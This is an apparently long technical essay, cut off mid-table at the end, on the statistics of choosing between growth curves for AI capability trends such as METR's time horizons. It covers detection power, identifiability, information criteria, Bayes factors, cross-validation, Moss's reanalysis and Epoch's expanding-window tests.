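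The usual test at the 5% level would miss a true bend of twice that size, 0.38, about half the time. Yet three years after the last model, at t = 4.5, such a bend puts the quadratic c · (4.5² − 0.75), or about 7.5 doublings, away from the straight-line forecast, which is a factor of about 180.

The formula is an approximation for large n and slightly overstates the error for 15 models. Summing over the 15 points exactly gives a standard error of 0.17, which changes the gap after three years to 6.6 doublings, or a factor of about 95. The rest of the figures here use exact sums. If the horizon doubles every 151 days on average, a bend of two standard errors means the doubling time falls from 261 days at the start of the record to 106 at the end. Most people would call that a dramatic acceleration, but the test would miss it about half the time. The three-curve example had even less chance of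 separating its curves, because its six release dates give a standard error of about 0.37 and the hyperbola's bend is only about 0.38.

Some assumptions are probably too pessimistic and others too optimistic. A straight line fitted to the six models of that example leaves a scatter of only about 0.34 doublings. With that value of σ, the undetected gap after three years would be a factor of about 22. But the scatter does not reflect errors shared by the models. The newest models also have the least precise horizon estimates. If σ is 1 for the last five of the 15 models and 0.5 for the rest, the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.22, even when the fit gives the noisier models less weight. A curve that starts to bend only in the last year is also harder to detect than a quadratic, because few models fall in the bent part.

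### What more data buy

If companies keep releasing models at the same rate, n grows in proportion to w, and the standard error falls in proportion to w^−2.5. Going from three years of data to four therefore roughly halves it. The table assumes five models a year, σ = 0.5 and an average doubling time of 151 days. Its last two columns describe a bend of two standard errors.

| Length of record | Standard error of c | Doubling time at start and end | Gap to the straight-line forecast three years later |
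|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, 15 models | 0.17 | 261 and 106 days | 95-fold |
| 4 years, 20 models | 0.085 | 210 and 118 days | 16-fold |
| 5 years, 25 models | 0.050 | 190 and 125 days | 7-fold |

Even five years of data still allow a sevenfold disagreement. Better measurement can reduce the wait for more data, since halving σ also halves the standard error. Testing twice as many models from the same three years reduces the standard error by only about 30%.

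Starting the record in 2019 would make it much longer. The formula then gives a very small standard error, but this is valid only if one smooth curve describes the whole period. The early models put a kink in METR's record, so an analyst who fits a quadratic across it would get a precise estimate of c that mostly reflects the kink.

### Errors that do not average out

The formula divides by √n because it assumes independent errors, but models released around the same time have partly shared errors. Suppose the 15 models come in five groups of three, each released close together, and half of the error variance is common to each group. The variance of a group's average is then twice what it would be with independent errors. The 15 models give about as much information about the bend as seven or eight independent ones would, and the standard error rises by about 40%. Testing more models from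 the same months would reduce only the independent half of the variance.

A gradually growing error in METR's human times does more harm. If it begins halfway through the record and makes the last horizon one doubling too high, a series with no bend will appear to have a bend of about 0.2. That is larger than the standard error in the three-year case, and adding more models will not reduce it.

### The simulation test

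The formula covers one pair of curves under simple assumptions. For other curves, uneven dates and shared errors, an analyst can simulate the comparison:

1. Fit each candidate curve to the real series, to get realistic parameter values.
2. Take one fitted curve as the truth and generate an artificial series from it, with the real release dates and realistic errors.
3. Fit every candidate to the artificial series and record which one scores best.
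4. Repeat this a thousand times or so, then do the same with each of the other curves as the truth.
5. Tabulate how often each candidate wins under each truth.

The errors in the second step need the most care. The best method is to simulate the test results themselves, then calculate horizons from them the way METR does. This can be done with the version of Nguyen and Fithian's analysis that allows for correlated results.

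The scoring rule should be the one the analyst will use on the real data. A quadratic with freely fitted curvature always fits at least as closely as a straight line, because a straight line is a quadratic with zero curvature. If closeness of fit were the only criterion, the straight line would never score better, even when it was the true model.

In a simple case, you can calculate the table without simulation. One such case has the same 15 models over three years, independent errors of 0.5 doublings, and three candidates with bends fixed at −0.17, 0 and +0.17. Fitting can adjust each candidate's level and average slope but not its bend. On the accelerating curve, the doubling time falls from 191 to 125 days over the record, about as much as on a hyperbola that reaches infinity five and a half years after the last model.

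| True curve | Slowing curve wins | Exponential wins | Accelerating curve wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| Exponential | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Accelerating | 7% | 24% | 69% |

When growth is truly exponential, the comparison picks the right curve 38% of the time, hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing among three curves. It does somewhat better with the other two curves and seldom picks one of them when the other is true. A fourth year of data raises the 38% to 68% and the 69% to 84%.

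Each row gives the chance of each result if a particular curve is true. Someone with real data knows the result and wants the probability that each curve produced it, which also depends on how plausible the curves were beforehand. If an analyst initially gives the exponential a probability of 60% and the other two curves 20% each, and the accelerating curve then wins the comparison, its probability rises only to 41%.

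Forecasters in other fields have run this kind of test. In work from 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam simulated data from known growth processes and concluded that measures of fit alone were not enough to tell which model had produced the data (quoted in Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, *Sigmoids behaving badly*, 2021).

### Why a ceiling stays hidden until the curve bends

Saturating growth is the hardest case because it flattens so gradually at first. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the horizon h falls −log₂(1 − h/K) doublings below the exponential it started on. Even at 30% of the ceiling, the shortfall is only about 0.5 doublings, the same as the error in one measurement. If the horizon initially doubles every 151 days, it takes about six months to go from 30% to 50% of the ceiling, the inflection point where growth in minutes per year starts to fall.

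All this assumes the curve is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a process that grows exactly exponentially up to half its ceiling and then starts to slow. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken below that point would be compatible with any higher ceiling. They also found that fits to early data tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated this way as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the slowdown starts early.

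Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last of them from November 2025. Their inflection point was 6 June 2025, less than six months before the end of the data. On METR's revised figures, the best horizon around that date was between o3's 121 minutes and GPT-5's 214. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling would be roughly four to seven hours. METR's later estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol are above that, although the one for Opus 4.6 is very imprecise. The fit minimised errors in minutes rather than in doublings, so the last few models, which have the longest horizons, largely determined it. Ge and colleagues intended the curve to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, not to serve as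 a forecast, and they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either view. Their second model gives basic ability and reasoning separate ceilings, and it puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026.

The same problem arises with epidemics, where there is far more data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, fitted a model of COVID-19 to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. In the model, people enter confinement at one daily rate and leave it at another. If few enough people remain free in the long run, the epidemic peaks and declines. Otherwise it only grows more slowly. The model matched the past cases well, but confinement brought about a peak in just 26% of the parameter sets compatible with them. The real peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the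 low probability may have been reasonable at the time.

The data were so uninformative because, in their model, the rate at which people leave confinement has little effect until most people are confined, just as a ceiling has little effect until the curve gets near it. With their median values, 6.2% of free people enter confinement each day and 0.7% of confined people leave it. On 29 March, eighteen days after the measures began, active cases are then growing by about 13% a day. If only 0.3% leave each day, cases are growing by about 12% a day on that date. In the long run, cases keep growing by about 2% a day at the higher leaving rate and slowly decline at the lower one.

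Castro and colleagues also fitted the model to noise-free artificial data, generated with rates at which confinement fails. Using only the growth phase, the fit still gave a 3% probability that confinement would succeed. Perfect data were therefore nearly enough to show that it would fail, but the range of possible case numbers remained wide. Their more important warning for AI is that growth slows whether confinement succeeds or fails. A lengthening doubling time for the horizon could likewise reflect either an approaching ceiling or a change to slower exponential growth.

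The type of growth can be easier to determine than the turning point. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* reports fits of a curve on which new cases rise as a power of the cases so far, where a power of 1 means exponential growth. Ten days of data were consistent with powers from about 0.5 to 1.0, so growth could have been exponential or slower. With 20 days or more, the estimate was around 0.6, clearly below exponential. The epidemic peaked on day 43, about three weeks after the data had ruled out exponential growth.

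### Identifiability and how to check it

Some parameters are impossible to estimate from a given kind of data, while others only need more or better data. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) explains this distinction. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if changes in other parameters can fully compensate for a change in it, so that the curve stays the same. Suppose a mechanism model assumes that compute doubles g times a year and that each doubling of compute doubles the horizon m times. The horizon then doubles g · m times a year. A rate of 2.4 could come from two compute doublings a year that each double the horizon 1.2 times, or from 1.2 compute doublings a year that each double it twice. No series of horizons, however long or precise, can separate g from m, but a record of how much compute companies used could.

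A parameter is practically non-identifiable when it affects the curve but the measurements are too few or too noisy to limit it on both sides. Wieland and colleagues call a parameter practically identifiable if its confidence interval is finite. This is a weak requirement for forecasting, because even a ceiling estimated to lie somewhere between ten hours and ten thousand years would meet it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) gives an example in which a population's ceiling, estimated from early and middle data, was identifiable in this sense but had an extremely wide confidence region.

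Wieland and colleagues recommend checking with a profile likelihood. The analyst fixes the parameter of interest at one value, refits all the others, and records the misfit χ², calculated by dividing each error by σ, squaring the results and adding them up. Repeating this over a range of values gives a profile. The values whose misfit is within 3.84 of the minimum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. A completely flat profile indicates a structural problem. If the profile rises past the 3.84 limit on one side but levels off below it on the other, the parameter is practically non-identifiable. If it rises past the limit on both sides, the interval is finite.

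For the logistic ceiling, the six models of the three-curve example and a σ of 0.5 give this profile:

| Ceiling | Misfit χ² |
|---|---|
| 250 minutes | 5.9 |
| 300 minutes | 5.0 |
| 400 minutes | 3.9 |
| 1,000 minutes | 2.5 |
| No ceiling (exponential) | 1.9 |

The limit is 1.9 + 3.84, or about 5.7, so the interval starts at a little over four hours and has no upper end. The earlier example gave a minimum of about 19 hours because its curves had to pass exactly through the first and last estimates. The lower end is below METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 because that estimate could be too high. Higher horizons from newer models would raise the lower end, but the interval will have an upper end only if growth visibly slows. Similarly, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the data hardly moved the date of infinity from its prior.

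Fitting software often reports a plus-or-minus figure based only on how steeply the misfit rises near the best value. Wieland and colleagues show that this figure can be finite even when the profile never reaches the limit on one side, so an analyst who relies on it may wrongly conclude that the data pin down the ceiling. When a profile has no upper end, the analyst can wait for more informative measurements or set the parameter from outside knowledge. Sandberg and colleagues tried the second approach in a simulation with 500 repetitions, estimating a true ceiling of 1 from five noisy points before the inflection. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. But they had assumed that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and both averages were close to the right answer partly because that range is centred on it.

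## Comparing how well the models fit the data they were fitted to

Choosing between growth curves by their error on the series they were fitted to is fair only if the curves are equally flexible, since a quadratic always fits at least as closely as a straight line. *Chapter 9 Model Comparison and Regularization*, from a set of course notes, fits ten points with a straight line and then with polynomials up to the sixth degree. Adding terms reduces the error but makes the fitted curve more uncertain.

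If horizons grow exponentially across 15 AI models, adding a quadratic term to a straight-line fit still reduces the squared error by about 8% on average. The extra term fits noise and makes forecasts worse.

METR's own method has had this problem. It originally gave each AI its own slope β in the curve that relates success to task length. Separate slopes can always match the fitted data at least as closely as a shared one, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all 26 AIs predicted results on left-out task families better on 11 of 12 measures. METR had also tried a separate spline for each AI, which predicted no better than the shared slope. A single spline shared by all the AIs did improve predictions.

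### Penalties for extra parameters

Three common criteria combine closeness of fit with a penalty for flexibility. Let L be the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under the best-fitting parameter values, k the number of fitted parameters and n the number of observations. Then

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

and a lower value is better.

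The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how badly the fitted curve would predict new data from the same source. Fitting makes −2 ln L too low by about 2k on average, so AIC adds a penalty of 2k. This approximation is poor when n is small, so AICc adds a further correction. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead approximates how probable the data are under a type of curve when the parameters are not known beforehand.

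An analyst who uses BIC will almost certainly find the true curve if it is among the candidates and the series is very long, while one who uses AIC will add a useless parameter about 16% of the time, however long the series is. This advantage of BIC counts for less with AI progress, because probably none of the candidates describes it exactly.

If the errors are normal and their size is unknown, −2 ln L equals n · ln(S/n) plus a constant, where S is the sum of squared errors. A straight line then has three parameters (level, slope and error size) and a quadratic has four. If there are 15 AI models and the quadratic reduces S by 20%, −2 ln L changes by 15 · ln 0.8, or −3.35, and the penalties for the extra parameter offset some or all of that gain.

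| Criterion | Extra penalty | Total change | Drop in squared error needed to choose the quadratic | How often this happens if growth is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.0 | −1.3 | 12% | 22% |
| BIC | 2.7 | −0.6 | 17% | 15% |
| AICc | 3.8 | +0.5 | 22% | 9% |

The quadratic has the better AIC and BIC, and the straight line has the better AICc, but none of the differences is large enough to matter. A BIC difference of 0.6 corresponds to odds of only about 1.4 to 1. If growth were exponential and the errors independent, a drop of 20% or more would still occur in 11% of such series.

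Even these modest differences depend on all 15 models being independent evidence. If the models share errors and so count as only seven or eight independent ones, the gain from the better fit falls by roughly half, to about 1.7, and the straight line has the better AIC too.

A model can also appear to win only because AIC penalizes extra parameters. In the profile of the logistic ceiling for the six-model example, the fit was best with no ceiling, so adding one doesn't improve the fit and raises the AIC by 2. An analyst could report that the exponential wins by two points, but those points come entirely from the penalty and are not evidence against a ceiling of, say, 1,000 minutes.

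The curves must also be fitted to data on the same scale. A logistic curve fitted to errors in minutes and an exponential fitted to errors in doublings have likelihoods on different scales. Vehtari (2020) explains in *Cross-validation FAQ* that these can be compared only after correcting for the change of scale. The simplest solution is to fit every curve to the logarithm of the horizon.

### What a Bayes factor adds

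A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two types of curve:

Bayes factor = p(data | quadratic) / p(data | straight line)

The probability of the data under each curve is an average over all the curve's possible parameter values, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. This automatically penalizes a flexible curve, because it spreads its probability over many possible series, most of which did not happen. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two curves' probabilities, and an analyst should multiply the prior odds by it. If the analyst thought the straight line twice as likely as the quadratic, and the Bayes factor is 4 in favor of the quadratic, the quadratic becomes twice as likely as the straight line.

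The Bayes factor depends on the prior for the parameters, even when the data are the same. In the 15-model case, the 20% drop in squared error means that the estimated bend is 1.7 standard errors from zero. We can use the standard error of 0.17 from the three-year example, treat the size of the errors as known, and give the bend a normal prior centred on zero. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.2, the Bayes factor is 1.5 to 1 in favour of the quadratic. With a standard deviation of 1, it favours the straight line by 1.4 to 1, and with 5, by nearly 7 to 1.

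A wide prior on the bend amounts to a strong and implausible claim here, even though it may look cautious. With a standard deviation of 5, more than four fifths of the prior probability is on bends so strong that the horizon would have been shrinking at one end of the three-year record. The quadratic then does badly because the prior favours implausible curves. It helps to translate a prior into doubling times before using it, since most people can judge whether a fall from 260 days to 110 is plausible but not whether a bend of 0.4 is.

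### Predicting each observation from the rest

Cross-validation estimates predictive accuracy without counting parameters. In its leave-one-out form, the analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the others, and records the logarithm of the probability that the fit gives to the missing observation. Doing this for every observation and adding up the results gives

ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all observations except yᵢ)

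which is an estimate of the expected log predictive density (ELPD), the total score the fitted model would get on average on a new data set of the same size from the same source. Higher is better. If a model gives an AI an 80% chance on a task, a success adds ln 0.8 = −0.22 to the score and a failure adds ln 0.2 = −1.61.

To compare two models, the analyst takes the difference in score for each observation, dᵢ, and sums the differences. The standard error of the sum is √n times the standard deviation of the dᵢ. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives an example with a difference of 10.2 and a standard error of 5.1. Plotting the individual differences also helps. In another of the paper's examples, the gap came from one model's poor predictions for 10 to 15 people who had not changed wells despite high arsenic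 levels.

The standard error is often too small, partly because each observation helps to predict all the others, so the terms are not independent. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) studied this by simulating 2,000 data sets for each setting, with between 16 and 1,024 observations per data set. They compared two regressions, one with an extra variable, much as a quadratic has an extra term. The standard error was least reliable when the two models made similar predictions, when there were fewer than about 100 observations, or when an outlier fitted neither model. When the extra variable had no effect, the distribution of errors remained lopsided however large the data set was.

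Vehtari's rule of thumb, based on these findings, is that a difference under 4 is small and a larger one should be compared with its standard error. The standard error is fairly reliable if there are over 100 observations and neither model is badly wrong. An answer on the forum for the statistical software Stan, *Interpreting elpd_diff*, suggests a much higher threshold, with a difference starting to be safe at around five standard errors.

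Sivula and colleagues add that when two models predict almost equally well, choosing the wrong one does little harm. That is true for new data resembling the old, but not for takeoff forecasts, which concern dates by which the curves have moved far apart. A small ELPD difference means that the past record does not favour either curve, but it does not measure how much the wrong choice would matter.

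### Moss's reanalysis of METR's task results

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses ELPD-LOO to compare growth curves. Moss took the statistical model from the scoring of exams, where it is known as an item-response model. For each attempt at a task,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where p is the chance of success, θ is the AI's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. A task's difficulty is the sum of an average that rises with the logarithm of human time and a random part, because some tasks are unusually hard for their length. The random part turned out to be large. A task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

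An AI's ability is likewise the sum of a trend, which depends on its release date, and a random departure from that trend. Moss tried four shapes for the trend and estimated everything at once instead of in METR's separate stages. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. The power law could bend up or down, and the estimates bent upwards. Moss concluded that the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth under this model.

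The four shapes had ELPDs within about 6 points of each other, but their forecasts, with 95% intervals in brackets, were much further apart.

| Shape of the trend | Horizon passes one month | Horizon passes 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
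| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Curve with a ceiling | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes its shape is correct. Someone unsure about the shape needs a range that covers all four rows, and that range has no upper end.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that some of these shapes would probably fit the record back to 2019 badly. When Moss refitted all four with the early data, the largest gap in ELPD was only about 3 points, and none of the shapes fit the kink that appears when models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet are included well. Moss prefers to leave out the early models, which is reasonable for a short-range forecast but discards the period in which a smooth accelerating curve and a sudden change of pace would look most different.

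Korenblit, a data science student who replied to Moss, fitted two straight lines to the abilities. The best-fitting break was in early 2024, when the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. In a combined forecast, the two-line curve received 64% of the weight and the single line 36%. But Korenblit says the two fitted almost equally well and calls the result "a lean, not a clear win".

A second dispute concerned horizons at 80% success. Moss pointed out that an 80% horizon can mean the task length at which an AI solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty. The first is much shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read Moss's two figures as about 5 and 110 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss had assumed that METR's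 method gives the second kind of horizon. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that it is closer to the first, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, easy and hard. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure fits either definition.

The choice of definition matters less for long-range dates than for estimates of current ability. In Moss's forecasts, switching from the longer to the shorter definition delays the 125-year horizon by 20 months with the straight line and 10 months with the quadratic. The choice of definition does not help to decide between the straight line and the quadratic.

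Barry's other point, which affects the trend more directly, is that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had done them. He recalls that where both an estimate and a real time existed, about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. Korenblit calculates that this implies a typical error of about 1.25 on the natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of 3.5. Korenblit's refit with errors of that size changed little.

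### Why six points are not odds of 400 to 1

It is tempting to convert an ELPD difference of 6 into odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. This would be right for the logarithm of a Bayes factor, but ELPD-LOO measures something else. The logarithm of the probability in a Bayes factor can be written as

ln p(data) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + ln p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

so each observation is predicted only from those before it, and the first ones almost entirely from the prior. ELPD-LOO predicts every observation from all the rest, and its purpose is to estimate performance on new data. It is therefore subject to sampling error, and that error can easily be as large as the difference itself.

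Suppose two growth curves differ by 6 points over 3,000 AI task results. The better curve gains an average of 0.002 points per result, which means it gives about 0.2% more probability to what happened. If the gain on individual results has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a small difference between two sets of predictions, the standard error of the total is √3000 × 0.1, or 5.5. Another sample of similar tasks could therefore easily reverse which curve fits better.

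*Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* describes how to use a normal distribution to convert a difference in scores and its standard error into the probability that the higher-scoring model predicts better. If the difference and the standard error are both 6, that probability is 84%, or odds of about 5 to 1. With a standard error of 3, the odds would be about 43 to 1. Both figures are probably too high, because the standard error is often too small. They also apply only to predicting more results like these, so the model that does this better can still be wrong about 2030.

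### Leaving out the right thing

The near-tie in Moss's comparison has another cause that has little to do with how similar the curves are. Removing one result still leaves the AI's results on all the other tasks, which already show how able it is, so the trend adds very little to the prediction of the removed result.

A rough calculation shows how little the choice of curve changes a prediction when the AI's other results are kept. Suppose those results determine its ability to within 0.2 doublings, while AIs typically lie 0.5 doublings from the trend. The best estimate of its ability then gives the trend a weight of only 14%. If two curves differ by half a doubling at the AI's date, the resulting estimates differ by 0.07 doublings, and the predicted chance of success on a task near 50% changes by one percentage point (with a β of 0.6, as in the earlier example). If the analyst removes all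 of that AI's results, the estimates differ by the full half-doubling and the predictions differ by about seven points.

Leaving out single results is a good test of the part of the model that describes tasks. Korenblit used it to compare distributions for how human completion times vary. A heavy-tailed distribution beat the usual log-normal one by 67 points, and the Weibull distribution, which Moss had suggested, was 122 points behind. Differences this large show that the method can clearly distinguish between candidates when the left-out observations depend on what is being tested.

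To test the trend, the analyst should leave out whole AI models, or every model released after a certain date. Vehtari makes a similar point about brain research, where it is more interesting to know whether a model works for a new brain than for another measurement of the same one. But leaving out whole groups greatly reduces the number of independent tests. Sivula and colleagues expect that if each group gets one joint score, the reliability of the standard error will depend on the number of groups. A reliable standard error needs about 100 observations, far more than fifteen AI models would provide, however many tasks each attempted.

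In a short series, a single AI model may also decide the result. If GPT-4 is left out of the six-model example, a straight line fitted to the other five predicts a horizon of 1.1 minutes for it, and a quadratic predicts about 0.04 seconds. METR's figure is 3.5 minutes. The quadratic fails because it has to extrapolate back almost two years from five models released within nine months. This is a good reason to be cautious about using quadratics on short series, but the whole comparison depends on one old model.

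Leaving out later models comes closest to the forecaster's task, but the results are noisy. Vehtari cites work in which leaving out blocks of a time series and scoring each block jointly selected models better than predicting only the future, because the scores varied less. This advantage may matter little for takeoff curves, since blocks from the middle of the record test interpolation, where the curves hardly differ.

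### Comparing the posterior with the prior

A simpler check works for a single parameter, such as the date at which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. The analyst plots the parameter's distribution before the fit (the prior) and after it (the posterior) on the same axes. If the two coincide, as they did for Moss's date of infinity, the data have added almost no information about the parameter.

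The posterior's spread matters as much as its centre, because a posterior can have the same centre as the prior and still be much narrower if the data happen to support the analyst's first guess. For the bend in the 15-model case, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.17 give a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. The posterior variance is 58% lower than the prior variance, so more than half of what the analyst now knows about the bend comes from the data.

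An unchanged posterior shows only that the data do not distinguish among the values the prior allowed. In the six-model example, hyperbolas that reached infinity before mid-July 2027 conflicted with METR's intervals. If a prior gives almost no probability to such early dates, the posterior cannot show that the data exclude them. Refitting with a wider prior would show whether they do, and refitting with a shifted one would show how much the forecast depends on the prior. Moss did not run such a sensitivity analysis because he expected it to matter little with so much data. That is probably right for the many tasks, but it is a less safe assumption for the shape of the trend, which depends on a small number of AIs.

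### Is any of the curves good enough?

All these comparisons are relative, so a curve can rank first even if it fits poorly. To check whether a curve fits well enough, the analyst has to compare its predictions directly with the measurements.

Calibration is one such check. When a well-calibrated model gives AIs a 70% chance of success, they succeed about 70% of the time. Moss's four fits had nearly identical calibration, with a mean squared error of 0.067 in the predicted probabilities, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. This is good evidence that the task model works overall, but not evidence for any of the trends, because the predictions for each AI depend mostly on its other results.

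Good overall calibration can also hide errors in one part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian grouped tasks into bands in which the time humans take varies by a factor of four, then plotted each AI's observed success rate in each band against the fitted curve. The flat stretch was visible for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. This kind of plot shows the misfit even if nobody has thought of a better curve.

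The equivalent check for the trend itself is a plot of the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted log horizons, against release date. The residuals should scatter around zero at every date. A U shape suggests a bend that the fitted curve lacks, and a sudden change of direction suggests a break. If the errors were independent, the last six residuals would all have the same sign only about 3% of the time. Shared errors make such runs more common, so the analyst should check whether the run persists when families of tasks are left out.

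## Testing the models on data they have not seen

Forecasters want to predict AI models that do not exist yet, so the most relevant test of a growth curve is how well it would have predicted later AI models from earlier ones. An expanding-window test, also called leave-future-out validation, checks this repeatedly:

1. Choose a cutoff date and fit every candidate curve to the AI models released up to then.
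2. Forecast the scores of the AI models released in a fixed period after the cutoff, such as six months.
3. Record how far each curve's forecasts are from the measured scores.
4. Move the cutoff forward by one AI model, refit, and repeat until the data run out.
5. Average each curve's errors over all the cutoffs.

Ordinary cross-validation leaves out AI models at random, which is too easy a test of a trend. If an analyst leaves Claude Opus 4 out of the six-model example, the fit still includes o3, released five weeks earlier, and GPT-5, released eleven weeks later. Almost any smooth curve through those two will pass close to Claude Opus 4. Models released around the same time also share measurement errors, so a flexible curve that follows those errors will predict the missing model well but still forecast future models badly.

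The scores of older AI models may also contain information from later ones. METR re-estimated many older horizons in January 2026. A capabilities index estimates benchmark difficulty and the ability of all the AI models together, so a new model's results can change the scores of older ones. A strict test would use the scores as they stood at each cutoff. The later scores can change too, and METR warned in March 2026 that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as AI models approached the limit of its tasks.

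### How far ahead to forecast

A longer forecast gives the curves more time to diverge but leaves fewer separate periods to test. The table shows how far the quadratic has moved from the straight line by the end of each forecast period. It uses the earlier example of 15 AI models over three years, where the doubling time falls from 261 to 106 days and a straight-line test misses the acceleration about half the time.

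| Forecast distance | Gap between the curves | Non-overlapping periods in two years of test data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.7 doublings | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.1 doublings | 4 |
| 12 months | 1.8 doublings | 2 |
| 24 months | 3.9 doublings | 1 |

A single measured horizon has an error of about half a doubling, so testing a forecast three months ahead mostly measures noise, while testing it two years ahead yields only one result. The analyst should choose how far ahead to test before seeing the scores, since that choice can change which curve scores best.

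The number of non-overlapping periods matters because an expanding-window test produces many more results than independent pieces of evidence. If companies set five records a year and the test looks six months ahead, each new AI model appears in two or three forecast periods, so one unusually high score counts against the same curve several times. Errors in different periods can also share a cause. If growth speeds up once, every straight line fitted before that date will forecast too low afterwards, so a dozen such misses are evidence of only one change.

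A curve can win this test without being the true one. Adding a quadratic term removes the error from ignoring the bend, but it adds error because the analyst has to estimate the bend from noisy data. With independent errors, the quadratic forecasts better on average only if the true bend is larger than the standard error of its estimate, and this holds at every forecast distance. In the 15-model example, the quadratic and the straight line forecast equally well on average when the doubling time falls from 191 to 125 days. If growth accelerates less than that, the straight line will usually forecast better even though it is the wrong curve.

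The early cutoffs favour simple curves much more strongly. With five AI models spread over one year, the standard error of the bend is about 2.1, which is larger than any plausible acceleration and twelve times as large as with 15 models over three years. If a straight line predicts slightly better than a curve that allows acceleration, that is therefore only weak evidence against acceleration. The result is more informative if the straight line predicts worse despite its advantage.

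### Scoring the whole forecast

A forecast should come with a probability distribution, because two curves can predict the same horizon with very different confidence. A proper score gives forecasters their best expected result when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Two common proper scores are

log score = −ln f(y)

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where y is the measured value, f is the forecast's probability density, F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both. CRPS stands for continuous ranked probability score. It has the same unit as the forecast, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error.

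Suppose two curves both predict a horizon of 7.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, one with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings and the other with 0.8. METR's estimate of 12 hours is 0.68 doublings higher. The narrower forecast has a log score of 2.27 and a CRPS of 0.51, while the wider one has 1.05 and 0.40 (lower is better on both). If METR had measured exactly 7.5 hours, the narrower forecast would have scored better on both measures. The log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily, so one surprising AI model can decide a whole comparison. The CRPS penalizes it less, which is useful when some of the surprise may come from the measurement.

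METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings. A forecast of METR's estimate should have at least that standard deviation, even if the forecaster knows the model's true horizon exactly. Both forecasts in the example had smaller standard deviations, so they were overconfident.

The analyst can avoid this difficulty by scoring forecasts directly against the task results. Nguyen and Fithian use a score that does this for any success level. At the 50% level, a stated horizon gets a penalty of 0.5 points for every failure on a shorter task and every success on a longer one. At the 80% level, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a shorter task and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. They average the score over nearby success levels because it is noisy at any single one. They also plot it for every level from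 0% to 100%, in a chart called a Murphy diagram. If one method has the lower score at every level, it also does better on every other proper score for pass-or-fail outcomes.

Nguyen and Fithian used these scores to compare ways of estimating horizons, testing each on families of tasks left out of the fit. Their fits don't use release dates, so their results are not evidence about the trend. But the same scores would work for an expanding-window test. A forecaster would predict the next AI model's horizon, and the prediction could be scored directly against METR's task results for that model, without first estimating its horizon.

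### Epoch's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough expanding-window test of AI progress so far. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and two indices that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score or the log horizon, and t is the number of years since the first observation.

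| Curve | Formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | can differ between the two groups, as can the level |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two joined at a breakpoint, as BIC decides | can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises steadily |
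| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | rises, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage per year |
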